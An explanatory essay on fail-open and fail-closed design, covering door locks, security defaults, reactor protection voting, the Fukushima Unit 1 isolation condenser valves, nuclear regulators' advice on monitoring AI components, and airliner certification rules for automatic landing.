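# Fail-open and fail-closed design in autonomous AI systems, and what aviation and financial rules require

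## What failing open and failing closed mean

Fail-open and fail-closed describe what an automated system does when part of it breaks, or when a check it depends on is missing. A system fails open if the action or service goes ahead anyway, and fails closed if the fault blocks it. Designers usually choose between the two in advance, because there is little time to think during a failure. The choice comes up in nuclear reactors, airliners, share trading, bank lending, driverless cars and AI agents that carry out tasks on people's computers.

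An electric door lock is a simple example. When the power fails, a fire exit should unlock, since people may be trapped behind it, but a vault should stay locked, since otherwise a thief could get in by cutting a cable. The designer has to decide whether it is worse to trap someone or to let someone in, and pick the default that avoids the worse harm.

iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012, revised for the 2024 building codes) explains that the door trade calls a lock "fail safe" if it needs power to stay locked, and "fail secure" if it needs power to unlock. Both labels usually describe only the outside of the door. On most electric locks, a person inside can turn the lever and leave with or without power. So an ordinary office door can fail closed for people coming in and still let people out.

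Fire-safety rules can require opposite defaults in the same building. Someone who has fled into a stairwell may need to get back onto another floor, so the 2024 International Building Code, a model code that binds only where a local authority adopts it, requires electric locks on stairwell doors to unlock when their power fails. On a fire door, an electric strike (the powered part of the frame that holds the latch) must keep the door latched when power fails, because an unlatched door is a poor barrier to fire. Making every lock fail safe would not resolve the conflict, and iDigHardware points out that it would also leave the building open to anyone during a power cut.

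A fail-open or fail-closed default needs a precise statement of which fault triggers it, and even "loss of power" can be ambiguous. Building codes require certain locks to "unlock upon loss of power", which the trade shortens to "fail safe". iDigHardware's *Fail Safe or Unlock Upon Loss of Power* (2024) notes that the two phrases stop being equivalent once an owner adds a battery or a generator. When the building loses power, the backup keeps supplying the fail-safe lock, so the door stays locked.

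### Words that change meaning between trades

A closed valve stops flow, while a closed electrical circuit lets current pass. An engineer who says a part "failed closed" may therefore mean that everything stopped or that everything kept running. Defining both terms by what happens to the action or service is safer. A system fails open if the action or service goes ahead despite the failure, and fails closed if it doesn't.

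"Fail-safe" is even more ambiguous. To a locksmith it means that the door unlocks when the lock fails, but in computer security it usually means that the system refuses access. In engineering more broadly, it means that failures have tolerable consequences, whether the system stops or keeps running, which is close to its meaning in aviation rules.

Aviation also uses two terms, fail-passive and fail-operational, for responses between stopping and carrying on. *Fail-passive Automatic Landing System*, a set of formal definitions posted on a pilots' forum, calls an automatic landing system fail-passive if a failure causes no significant deviation in the aircraft's path or attitude but the system does not complete the landing. The pilot then takes over. One way to build such a system is to run two autopilots and compare them, so that a disagreement reveals the fault. A fail-operational system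 can lose a part and still land the aircraft. The failure uses up its spare capacity, and under Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition*, it then works as a fail-passive system.

Finance has its own terms for deliberate stops. A hard block is a stop the user cannot override, as when a trading system refuses an order above a fixed size. A soft block is a warning the user can override. A kill function immediately cancels orders or halts an automated system.

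### The security argument for failing closed

The classic argument for refusing by default is about access to computer files. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists "fail-safe defaults" as one of eight design principles. Under this principle, which they say E. Glaser proposed in 1965, a system refuses access unless a rule expressly permits it. The alternative is to allow everything except what a rule forbids.

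Part of their case for denying access by default is that some files in a large system will get too little attention, and a neglected file is better out of reach than open to all. Their stronger argument is that mistakes are easier to notice when a system fails closed. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains. An error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

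This is a good argument, but it assumes that a wrong refusal does little harm before someone corrects it, which is true of a locked file but not of a locked fire exit. Saltzer and Schroeder write that their principles serve best as warnings, not as absolute rules. They also list "unauthorized denial of use", in which an intruder stops a legitimate user from reaching information, as one of three kinds of security violation. If a system shuts whenever its checks fail, an attacker can easily commit that violation by breaking a check.

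A single door can combine both approaches. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the 1975 principle with a shop's alarmed emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

### Three different triggers

People talk about "failure" as if it were one event. At least three events can set off a default, and they carry different information.

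The simplest case is a detected fault, such as a sensor returning an impossible reading or two computers disagreeing when they should agree. The symptom usually gives some clue to what is broken.

An unavailable monitor gives no information about the action it was supposed to check. Suppose a payment service sends every transfer to a fraud checker that is down 1% of the time, and one transfer in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the service fails closed, it holds up 1% of all transfers, and 999 in every 1,000 of those are legitimate. Blocks like these, triggered when nothing was wrong, are called spurious stops. If the service fails open, about one transfer in 100,000 is a fraud that gets through unchecked.

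Those (invented) figures, which make failing open look attractive, depend on outages and frauds being unrelated. If fraudsters learn to disable the checker first, every fraud could arrive during an outage, raising the unchecked share a hundredfold, to one in 1,000. A similar link can arise by accident in a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once, as when a power cut stops both a machine and its alarm.

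A model can be uncertain even when nothing is broken. The camera and software may both be working while the model still can't classify an object in the picture. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify something 100 metres ahead. The report advises slowing down and moving closer, which may resolve the uncertainty, and perhaps turning up the headlights at night. The vehicle then gathers more information while reducing the harm a mistake could do, which is neither failing open nor failing closed.

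A model can also abstain, declining to answer or act because it is too unsure or lacks something it needs. Or it can escalate, passing the decision to a person or another system with the authority to make it. How much uncertainty is too much depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. All of these responses rely on the model's confidence being accurate, so the National Academies report calls for calibrated uncertainty. For example, if a component assigns a probability of 0.99 to a set of places a pedestrian may go next, the pedestrian should end up in one of them 99% of the time.

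Confusing hardware faults with ordinary uncertainty leads to bad designs. A car that treated every unfamiliar object as a hardware fault would barely make progress. If it treated a dead camera as ordinary uncertainty, it might creep forward without being able to see, as if moving would improve its view.

### When nothing detects the error

A fail-open or fail-closed default takes effect only when a fault is detected. If a system is wrong and nothing detects the error, the choice of default makes no difference.

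Machine learning makes this a practical worry. The National Academies report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Such a system may well label a photograph of a dog in the snow "bear" while every component is working and there is no alarm to trigger a fail-open or fail-closed default.

Engineers can add a second component to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can make errors too. A trained network tends to represent only the features its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from the old ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the detector will miss the difference. Engineers can test the detector on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but they cannot check before deployment whether those objects resemble the ones the system will later encounter. Detectors meant to keep a system within its intended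 conditions have the same problem. For example, a car designed only for motorways in daylight and good weather may need computer vision to check for fog, and computer vision can make mistakes.

Some designers add run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor can take control from a complex component during operation. The monitor can check a basic condition, such as whether the aircraft is too close to the ground, without judging how the complex component reached its decision. This catches some errors that would otherwise go undetected, and the choice between failing open and failing closed matters only once an error is detected.

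A monitor can also break. Failure on demand is a protective system's failure to act when it was needed, and it is hard to detect in advance because a broken monitor looks much like a working one that has had no reason to act. Spurious stops are noticed immediately and annoy people. This probably pushes operators towards loosening their safeguards, since until an accident happens, all the complaints are about unnecessary stops.

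### When stopping is safe

Failing closed protects people only if stopping is harmless. This requires a safe state, which is a condition the system can stay in without causing harm, and the system must be able to reach it in time.

Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them, and a train stopped on the track is usually in a tolerable position. An airliner at cruising height cannot safely stop where it is. Its nearest safe state is on a runway, possibly hours away, and something has to fly it there. Cars fall between the two. When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it seeks a stable, stopped state that the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Stopping on the hard shoulder may achieve this, but stopping on a level crossing does not.

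When an autonomous system stops, handing control to a human is safe only if the human has enough time to act. *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, a circular that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in May 2026, includes sample flight-manual wording on how much height an aircraft loses when a simulated autopilot malfunction drives the controls hard over. In level flight, the aircraft loses 370 feet if recovery starts three seconds after the pilot recognises the problem. On approach, it loses 23 feet after a one-second delay, and a negligible amount if the pilot reacts at once. An aircraft can survive a 370-foot drop at cruising height, but it would hit the ground if the drop began at 200 feet.

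When stopping and continuing are both unsafe, a person can sometimes replace the default. US workplace rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) allow an exit door to be locked from the inside only in mental, penal or correctional facilities, and only if supervisors are continuously on duty and the employer has a plan for getting the occupants out. The door may stay locked in a fire because someone who can open it is always there.

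### What "required" means

Laws and regulators can call for a particular default in four ways, and the word "required" means something different in each.

A required behaviour can be a condition of approving a design before use. In aviation, this approval is called type certification, and to get a certificate the manufacturer must show the regulator that the design meets the rules. Permission to use the design in a given way may be separate. Under the FAA circular, manufacturers are to state in the flight manual that meeting its landing criteria "does not constitute operational approval" for Category III use, which means landings in very poor visibility.

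A binding conduct rule works differently. Nobody has to inspect the equipment beforehand, but whoever runs it must comply every day and can be penalized for failing to. The exit-door rule in the Code of Federal Regulations is an example. Employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge, and the door must be free of any device that could restrict escape if the device fails. This is an explicit legal duty to fail open, but it lets the employer choose the mechanism. J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Electronic door opening device used with a security system* (1981) reproduces a letter in which the US workplace safety agency considered pressure pads that release a security lock when an employee steps on them. The agency found that the pads appeared to comply, provided that the system opened in a power failure.

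A regulator may instead ask a firm for an attestation, a formal statement that its controls meet a standard. The firm must be able to defend that statement, but the regulator may never have examined the system. An attestation is therefore much better evidence of who will answer for a failure than of how the system will behave during one.

Voluntary guidance is the easiest to misread, because it can use the word "must" often. According to the FAA circular, its contents lack the force of law, and its mandatory terms apply only to applicants who choose the method it describes. The underlying regulations are binding, but an applicant may satisfy them with another method if it can persuade the FAA that the method is good enough. Because of that extra step, the guidance probably shapes more designs than its legal status suggests.

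## Reactor shutdown systems and the cooling valves at Fukushima Unit 1

In a reactor emergency, the chain reaction must stop, and water must then keep cooling the fuel, which still produces heat through radioactive decay. A power cut can trigger the shutdown by itself, but it makes cooling much harder. In March 2011, Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down as intended, but a default meant to contain leaks then helped cut off its cooling.

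### How a power cut stops the chain reaction

Control rods stop a chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic latches hold the rods above the core. When the protection system's sensors and logic detect dangerous conditions, they open the breakers that supply power to the latches, and the rods fall into the core under their own weight. Engineers call this a trip. A power cut has the same effect, because the latches can't grip without current.

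Unit 1 was a boiling-water reactor, a type whose control rods enter from below, so gravity cannot insert them. Instead, pressurized water drives the rods upward when a set of valves opens. Compressed air holds these valves shut, and electrically powered pilot valves keep the air in. If the electricity or the air pressure fails, the valves fail open and the water drives the rods in, so the reactor fails closed by shutting down.

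In both designs, a minor electrical fault can shut down the reactor unnecessarily, and the owner loses revenue from the electricity the plant would have sold. Designers accept this because a reactor with its control rods inserted is much safer than one running without protection, as long as it is still being cooled.

### What Criterion 23 requires

The US version of this principle is Criterion 23 of the General Design Criteria, which regulators adopted in 1971. According to the eCFR, the online US Code of Federal Regulations, the protection system must "fail into a safe state" or into a state shown to be acceptable on "some other defined basis". The requirement covers conditions such as disconnection, loss of electric power or instrument air, and harsh environments, including extreme heat or cold, fire, pressure, steam, water and radiation.

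The criterion doesn't mention stopping. The safe state for the control rods is clearly "in". But Criterion 20 also requires the protection system to start safety equipment when it senses an accident, and the right response to a power cut is less obvious for that equipment. In many pressurised-water plants, for example, the logic that triggers the water spray inside the containment building needs power to act, because an unwanted spray would drench the equipment there. The phrase "some other defined basis" leaves room for such choices, but the applicant must define the basis and show that the failed state meets it.

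The examples in Criterion 23 are also limited to disconnection, loss of energy and adverse environments. The words "such as" leave the list open, but software errors don't clearly fit it, and neither does a channel that appears to work but gives a plausible wrong reading.

Criterion 23 is a condition of approval, in the previous section's terms. According to the introduction reproduced in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the criteria are minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those the regulator has already licensed, and guidance for other kinds. Some criteria may not suit some water-cooled plants, in which case the applicant must identify and justify each departure.

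In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would explicitly let applicants deviate from the General Design Criteria without an exemption. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". It was probably still pending in early October, because FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency then called a different rule, on reusing test data, its first major change to reactor regulations since the executive order behind both rules.

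### Voting between channels

A protection system usually has several sensor channels measuring the same thing, and a voting rule sets how many of them must signal a trip before one happens. To illustrate the effect of the rule with invented numbers, suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of giving a false signal in any given month. Assume also that the channels fail independently and that two false signals in the same month are simultaneous, which slightly overstates the number of spurious trips.

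Under one-of-two voting, either channel can trip the reactor. The system then misses a real emergency only if both channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But either channel can also cause a spurious stop, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99% a month. Two-of-two voting trips the reactor only when both channels agree, so the chance of a spurious stop falls to 1 in 10,000 a month, but the chance of missing a real emergency rises to 1.99%.

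With two-of-three voting, the trip fails if at least two channels miss. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, plus 0.01³ for the case where all three miss, which comes to 0.000298. The probability of a spurious stop is the same. With two-of-four voting, the trip fails only if at least three channels miss, which has a probability of 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about 4 in a million. But six pairs of channels could now raise a false alarm together, so spurious stops are about twice as likely as with two-of-three.

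The last column of the table adds a common cause, explained below.

| Voting rule | Spurious stops per million months | Missed trips per million emergencies, channels independent | Missed trips per million emergencies, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 19,900 | 100 | 590 |
| Two of two | 100 | 19,900 | 19,400 |
| Two of three | 298 | 298 | 769 |
| Two of four | 592 | 4 | 503 |

Two-of-two voting by itself would violate US Criterion 21, which requires that no single failure disable the protection function, because one dead channel would prevent a shutdown. The same criterion requires that staff be able to test the system while the reactor runs, which is a good reason for a fourth channel. Taking one channel out of a two-of-four system leaves two-of-three, while taking one out of a two-of-three system leaves two-of-two, unless staff set the missing channel to "trip", in which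 case either remaining channel can shut the reactor down by itself.

Criterion 23 also affects the vote. If a channel that loses power counts as a vote to trip, a blown fuse in one channel of a two-of-four system supplies one of the two votes needed to stop the reactor. If all four channels lose power, the reactor trips.

### When the channels fail together

Suppose that 5% of each channel's misses come from a cause that disables all the channels at once, such as a technician making the same calibration mistake on every one. That common cause has a probability of 0.05 × 0.01, or 500 in a million, and it causes a miss under every voting rule in the table. Each channel's remaining 0.95% chance of a miss is still independent of the others.

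The common cause affects the two-of-four system most, raising its missed trips from 4 to 503 in a million and accounting for 99% of them. It accounts for 85% of missed trips in the one-of-two system and 65% in the two-of-three. It has little effect on the two-of-two system because ordinary single faults already cause that system to miss so many emergencies.

With the common cause included, going from two channels to four cuts missed trips only from 590 to 503. The extra hardware mainly reduces spurious stops. A fifth or sixth identical channel would barely reduce missed trips, since no number of identical channels can bring them below 500. Reducing them further requires equipment that the same cause doesn't disable, such as a second system that measures something different. Criterion 22 therefore calls for diversity in design "to the extent practical".

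NRC staff guidance cites concern about common-mode failures in early 1969. Yet the introduction to the General Design Criteria still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which it has no settled requirements. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, included that item in its notice adopting the criteria. Applicants still have to address such failures, but the criteria don't specify how much protection is enough.

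The definition of a "single failure" counts several failures from one occurrence as one. On that reading, a flood that disables every power supply is a single failure, but the definition helps only if the designer anticipated a flood that high.

### How Unit 1 lost its cooling

A Japanese government committee led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura reconstructed the accident in reports published in 2011 and 2012. The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March. The control rods went in, the plant lost its outside electricity, and the emergency diesel generators started. Six minutes after the earthquake, the isolation condenser, an emergency cooling system, came on automatically.

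An isolation condenser needs no pump. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes that run through a large tank of cold water, condenses there, and flows back to the reactor by gravity. The water in the tank slowly boils away into the outside air. Unit 1 had two of these loops, and as long as their valves were open, they could cool the reactor for several hours before anyone had to refill the tanks.

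At first the condenser cooled the reactor faster than the plant's limit of 55°C an hour, so the operators shut it off, then ran one loop intermittently by opening and closing a single valve. They had just closed that valve when the main tsunami wave arrived, shortly after 15:35, and flooded the electrical rooms. Unit 1 lost both its alternating-current supply and the battery-backed direct current that ran its controls and instruments.

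The condenser's pipes carried reactor steam out through the containment wall. If one broke outside the wall, steam would escape into the building, so each loop had four isolation valves and a circuit that measured the flow to detect a break. The circuit was designed to send a "close" signal to the valves if it detected a break or lost its control power. When the flood cut off the direct current, the circuit sent the signal, although the flood had not broken a pipe.

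The valves themselves had a different default, because they had electric motors and a motor-driven valve stays where it is when it loses power. The two valves outside the containment ran on direct current and the two inside on alternating current, so each valve's final position depended on which supply failed first. Both defaults were sensible on their own, but together they produced a system whose failed state nobody could predict. The investigators couldn't establish how far the inner valves had closed.

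The operators couldn't read the valve positions off the control panel because the indicator lights had lost power. At about 18:18 some of the lights came back, and the operators saw that two outer valves on one cooling loop were shut. They had closed one themselves. The other normally stays open, and they hadn't touched it, which suggested that the isolation signal had closed it. They opened both valves and saw steam above the building, but the steam soon stopped. Worried that the tank might have run dry, they closed one of the valves again a few minutes later.

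The steam more likely faded because little was getting through the inner valves than because the tank had run dry. When TEPCO, the plant's owner, inspected the tank that October, it was still about 65% full, compared with a normal level of about 80%.

The site's emergency centre and TEPCO's head office, which were directing the response, didn't learn of that last closure and still believed that the condenser was cooling the reactor. At about 21:19 a gauge showed the water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel, a reassuring reading that was almost certainly wrong. The plant's managers became convinced that the condenser had failed only shortly before midnight, after a high pressure reading in the containment. By then the fuel had probably been melting for hours. Fire engines began pumping water into the reactor early the next morning, and that afternoon hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded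 and blew the top off the building.

The committee criticised the staff and TEPCO for not working out what the loss of control power implied. Someone who knew the circuit could have inferred within minutes of the flood that a "close" signal had gone out, but none of the operators on duty had run an isolation condenser in actual operation before. Better knowledge probably would not have saved the condenser, since nobody could reach or power the inner valves. But it would have given the staff a reason to start several hours earlier on arranging other ways to get water into the reactor.

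A separate commission appointed by Japan's parliament would not rule out that the earthquake had opened a small leak in the reactor's piping before the tsunami arrived. The government committee found no evidence of a break in the condenser's pipes. The disagreement shows why designers worry about leaks here and how hard it is to check for one without working instruments.

### Closed against leaks, open for cooling

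The valves at Unit 1 served both containment and cooling, and no single valve position was safer for both. Closing a valve was safer for containment, because radioactive material could escape through a pipe in the containment wall. But cooling needs a path for steam to leave and water to return, so for cooling it was safer to keep the valve open.

A reactor still needs cooling after a trip. An hour after shutdown, it produces roughly 1.5% of the heat it produces at full power. For Unit 1, which produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, that is around 20 megawatts, enough to boil away the water covering the fuel within hours.

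US rules require both cooling and isolation, though they did not apply to Japanese plants. Criteria 34 and 35 in the eCFR require systems that remove this leftover heat and cool the core after a leak. Those systems must work on either onsite or offsite power alone, even with a single failure. For pipes that penetrate the containment, Criteria 55 and 56 require automatic isolation valves to take "the position that provides greater safety" when they lose actuating power. The criteria sensibly do not specify "closed", but the designer must still choose one position, and on a cooling line the safer position depends on whether the pipe has broken or the site has lost power.

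The designers of Unit 1 made the cooling valves close both when the detector sensed a pipe break and when the detector itself failed, although a failed detector gives no information about the pipe. This was defensible if only the detection circuit failed, because the reactor would lose a cooling loop it might not need, and the second loop and a steam-driven pump could take over. But the flood cut the control power for all of them, so it triggered the closure and also disabled the backups that made closure tolerable.

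A designer could reduce the problem by having the valves close only when the circuit detects a break, but they would then stay open if a real break happened during a blackout. Putting the circuit's batteries out of the water's reach and apart from the others seems better to me than either default, because the circuit would be less likely to lose power when the other batteries fail.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

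Nuclear regulators have published advice on AI but few firm requirements. The most detailed treatment of failure is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It is advice to the regulator and doesn't bind plant owners.

Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in an AI component on its own, so a safety argument would have to rest on the system around it. The argument could be that every possible output is harmless, for instance because a physical stop prevents a valve from opening too far. It could also be that other parts of the system catch dangerous outputs in time, or that some remaining danger is acceptable because the AI prevents something worse.

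The report describes three kinds of monitor for catching dangerous outputs. An environment monitor checks whether the AI is working in the conditions it was built for. A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty or stress. A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against fixed limits. The system should normally run inside an "operational envelope", where it is safe and effective. If a problem pushes it out of the envelope, it may recover without help as long as it remains safe and effective. Otherwise the monitors should intervene.

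The right intervention depends on the application. Adelard says that recovery typically means reaching a safe state, handing over to another system, or both. A conventional backup is unlikely to be available, because people tend to use AI for tasks that ordinary software can't do, so the handover will probably be to a person. The report adds that operators need to know the system's current state and any recent changes to it, information that the emergency centre at Fukushima lacked.

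Adelard is also sceptical of the monitors, because limits tight enough to be easy to check give up much of the benefit of using AI. It advises against relying heavily on detectors for unfamiliar inputs. It considers confidence values approximations at best, and says engineers should not treat them as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations. This is hard to reconcile with the National Academies' call for calibrated uncertainty, unless someone can show that a particular model's confidence is calibrated in the conditions where it will run.

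Another weakness of health monitors is that they are usually part of the AI or depend on its outputs, so whatever makes the AI err may make the monitor err too. In the two-of-four example, extra channels lost nearly all their benefit when 5% of failures had a shared cause. A monitor built from the same model and data as the component it watches could easily share far more than 5% of its failures with that component. Behaviour monitors that use separate sensors and simple limits should do better. One of Adelard's examples is an interlock on the valves of a cooling system. The designers of such an interlock would also have to decide what it does when the power fails.

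The report recommends that any assurance framework start with AI that gives information or advice, or that has limited control, such as adjusting one actuator within set bounds. According to the report, full autonomy is likely to be acceptable only where every possible behaviour is safe, as with a robot in an enclosed space where it can't do any damage.

Other official documents are more general. Adelard lists a September 2024 white paper by the British, Canadian and US regulators on considerations for developing AI in nuclear applications, a 2022 survey by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a strategic plan from the NRC. None of these contains an equivalent of Criterion 23 for AI. In the US, Criterion 23 would still apply to the protection system of a water-cooled plant that used AI elsewhere. Criterion 24 would also require the plant's protection and control systems to be separate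 enough that the trip would still work if a controller failed.

In *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, MIT engineer Valiaveedu (2026) proposes building on that separation by pairing an adaptive AI system with "Guardian Angels", conventional deterministic systems that take over when risk rises. This form of run-time assurance would let the AI pursue efficiency while older, better-understood equipment handled safety. His examples of Guardian Angels are the reactor protection system, which stops the chain reaction, and the emergency diesels, which have to start and keep running.

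## The airliner safety rule and automatic landing

A reactor's protection system can respond to almost any internal fault by inserting the control rods. An airliner in flight has no equivalent, so its designers have to work out how each failure would affect the aircraft as it keeps flying. The main US rule on this, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers most of an airliner's equipment, from the hydraulics to the autopilot, and a design must comply with it to receive type certification.

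### What changed in 2024

The FAA amended the rule in 2024. LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces the older wording, which was mainly about probability. Any failure condition that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" had to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and its occupants, whichever faults caused it.

The amended rule keeps that test for the worst failure conditions, which it calls catastrophic, and adds that no single failure may cause one. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on how to comply, designers assume that any one component will fail during any one flight, so a manufacturer can't comply by showing that a part almost never breaks. A "single failure" also includes any group of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent, so two computers that share a power supply may count as one. The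 exceptions are narrow. A manufacturer can argue that a failure is so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule it out, but it may not use a probability calculation to make that argument. It can also show that the failure would be catastrophic only in operating or environmental conditions that are extremely remote. The FAA may accept other well-justified exceptions case by case.

The other big change concerns hidden faults. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice announcing the amendment, the old rules did not stop the agency from certifying an airliner in which a hidden fault plus one more failure could cause an accident. An advisory group recommended consistent criteria in May 2010. European regulators adopted them in January 2020, and the US version took effect in September 2024. It applies to manufacturers seeking new certificates, so most airliners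 in service today were designed under the older rules.

The rule is law, but the circular describes only one of the accepted ways to comply with it. The figure of one in a billion that engineers attach to the rule's phrase "extremely improbable" comes from the circular. Following the circular doesn't guarantee approval, because the FAA can demand more evidence if it learns that a particular design could follow the circular's method and still not meet the rule.

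### Severity classes and the origin of one in a billion

The circular sorts failure conditions into five classes by the severity of their effects. Each class has an upper limit on average probability per flight hour, and the limit is lower for more severe classes.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | None |
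| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion |

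The word "about" gives some leeway. For the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit, because component failure-rate data are rarely precise.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed a design had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, or one per billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

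A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, accumulates 75 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit would have roughly a 1 in 13 chance of ever occurring in that fleet, which is a fair reading of "not anticipated to occur". But if the design had 100 such conditions, they would cause seven or eight catastrophes on average. The FAA says that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. This safety record is probably partly because few conditions are right at the limit. The ban on single failures also rules out many dangerous designs, whatever their calculated probability.

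### Hidden failures

If a backup pump seizes and nobody notices, the aircraft flies normally but has no protection if the main pump fails too. The rule calls such an undetected fault latent. If it could combine with other failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition, it is a *significant* latent failure, and the manufacturer must eliminate it where practical, usually by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. Where elimination isn't practical, the manufacturer must shorten the time the fault can stay hidden, preferably with automatic self-tests and only as a last resort with inspections at long intervals.

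The circular treats that time as short enough if the fault's average rate, multiplied by the longest time it could go unnoticed, is no more than 1 in 1,000. If the backup pump seizes once every 100,000 hours on average, someone or something has to check it at least every 100 hours.

The rule is strictest for catastrophes that need only two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that adding another backup or monitor would be impractical. It must then limit the probability of both the hidden fault and the failure that would follow it. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup pump has seized, the main pump may fail no more than about once per million hours, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 is one in a billion. If the main pump fails ten times as often, the chance that the backup has seized must fall to 1 in 10,000, and the backup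 must be checked every 10 hours.

The alarm that reports a fault can also fail. If a system's failure without warning would be catastrophic, it must be extremely improbable that the system and its alarm both fail. Manufacturers also have to limit false alarms, and they may suppress some warnings during take-off and other critical moments, when a pilot's reaction could be more dangerous than the fault.

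### What "fail-safe" covers

The FAA lists eleven fail-safe design techniques and says that using only one is seldom enough. Some make failure less likely: building parts well and retiring them before they wear out, choosing components with a proven record so that several are unlikely to fail on one flight, and leaving margins for unforeseen conditions.

Other design techniques deal with what happens after a part breaks. Redundancy, such as a second engine or hydraulic system, lets the function continue. Isolation stops one failure from causing another, for instance by routing two sets of pipes through different parts of the aircraft. Designers can also limit how much damage a failure does, or design a failure path so that if a part breaks, it does so in the least harmful way. For example, an autopilot can be designed to disconnect when its computers disagree.

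Disconnecting is useful only if someone takes over, so the list also includes warnings and procedures for the crew, and ways to check a component's condition. The last technique is to tolerate foreseeable human errors in design, manufacture, maintenance and flight.

The list therefore covers both continuing and stopping, and the rule applies the same test to both, based on how bad the result is and how often it happens. A reactor that loses all its protection channels shuts down, but an airliner that loses its cargo-fire protection in flight has to keep flying at least as far as an airport. The FAA accepts that a single failure may disable such a system, provided the loss meets the standard for a major failure condition, because a fire would also have to break out before anyone was in danger.

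The FAA sometimes abandons this framework when nobody can estimate the probabilities. It exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from the probability and single-failure requirements because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds. Separate rules prescribe the equipment's features and reliability tests instead.

### Decision height and alert height

Automatic landing is a good test of this approach, because the same fault can require opposite responses a few seconds apart. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) classify low-visibility approaches by decision height, the height at which pilots must abandon the landing unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights to continue. Category I has a decision height of 200 feet or more, Category II goes down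 to 100 feet, and Category III covers anything lower, including landings with no decision height, in which the pilots need not see the runway before touchdown.

In Category III, a fail-passive landing system is enough if the decision height is 50 feet or more. With a lower decision height, the aircraft needs a fail-operational system, which can be fully automatic or a hybrid that backs up the automatic system with guidance on a transparent display in front of the pilot. If there is no decision height, the fail-operational system must be fully automatic.

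Fail-operational systems also have an alert height, which is based on the equipment rather than the view outside. If part of the system fails above the alert height, the crew abandon the approach or switch to a higher decision height that the remaining equipment can support. If it fails below that height, the aircraft continues the landing. EASA requires an alert height of at least 100 feet, and it should not normally exceed 300 feet.

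### A fault at 150 feet

An airliner approaching at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends about 12 feet per second. If one of its landing computers fails at 150 feet in thick fog, roughly 12 seconds remain before the aircraft reaches the ground.

If the aircraft has a fail-passive system and a decision height of 50 feet, the system detects the fault and disconnects, leaving the aircraft on its path and in trim. Both pilots get an unambiguous warning. They are still about eight seconds from reaching the height where they expected to see the runway, so they will normally go around (add power and climb away). The automatic landing has failed closed, but the aircraft is still flying and a person now controls it.

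If the same fault happens at 30 feet, the pilots have already seen part of the runway and can either land by hand or go around. EASA allows a fail-passive system to disconnect below the decision height up to once in every 1,000 approaches. That rate is far higher than one in a billion, but it applies only to a clean disconnection with a pilot ready to act. Unless a fault is extremely remote, the system must detect and neutralise it before it significantly disturbs the aircraft.

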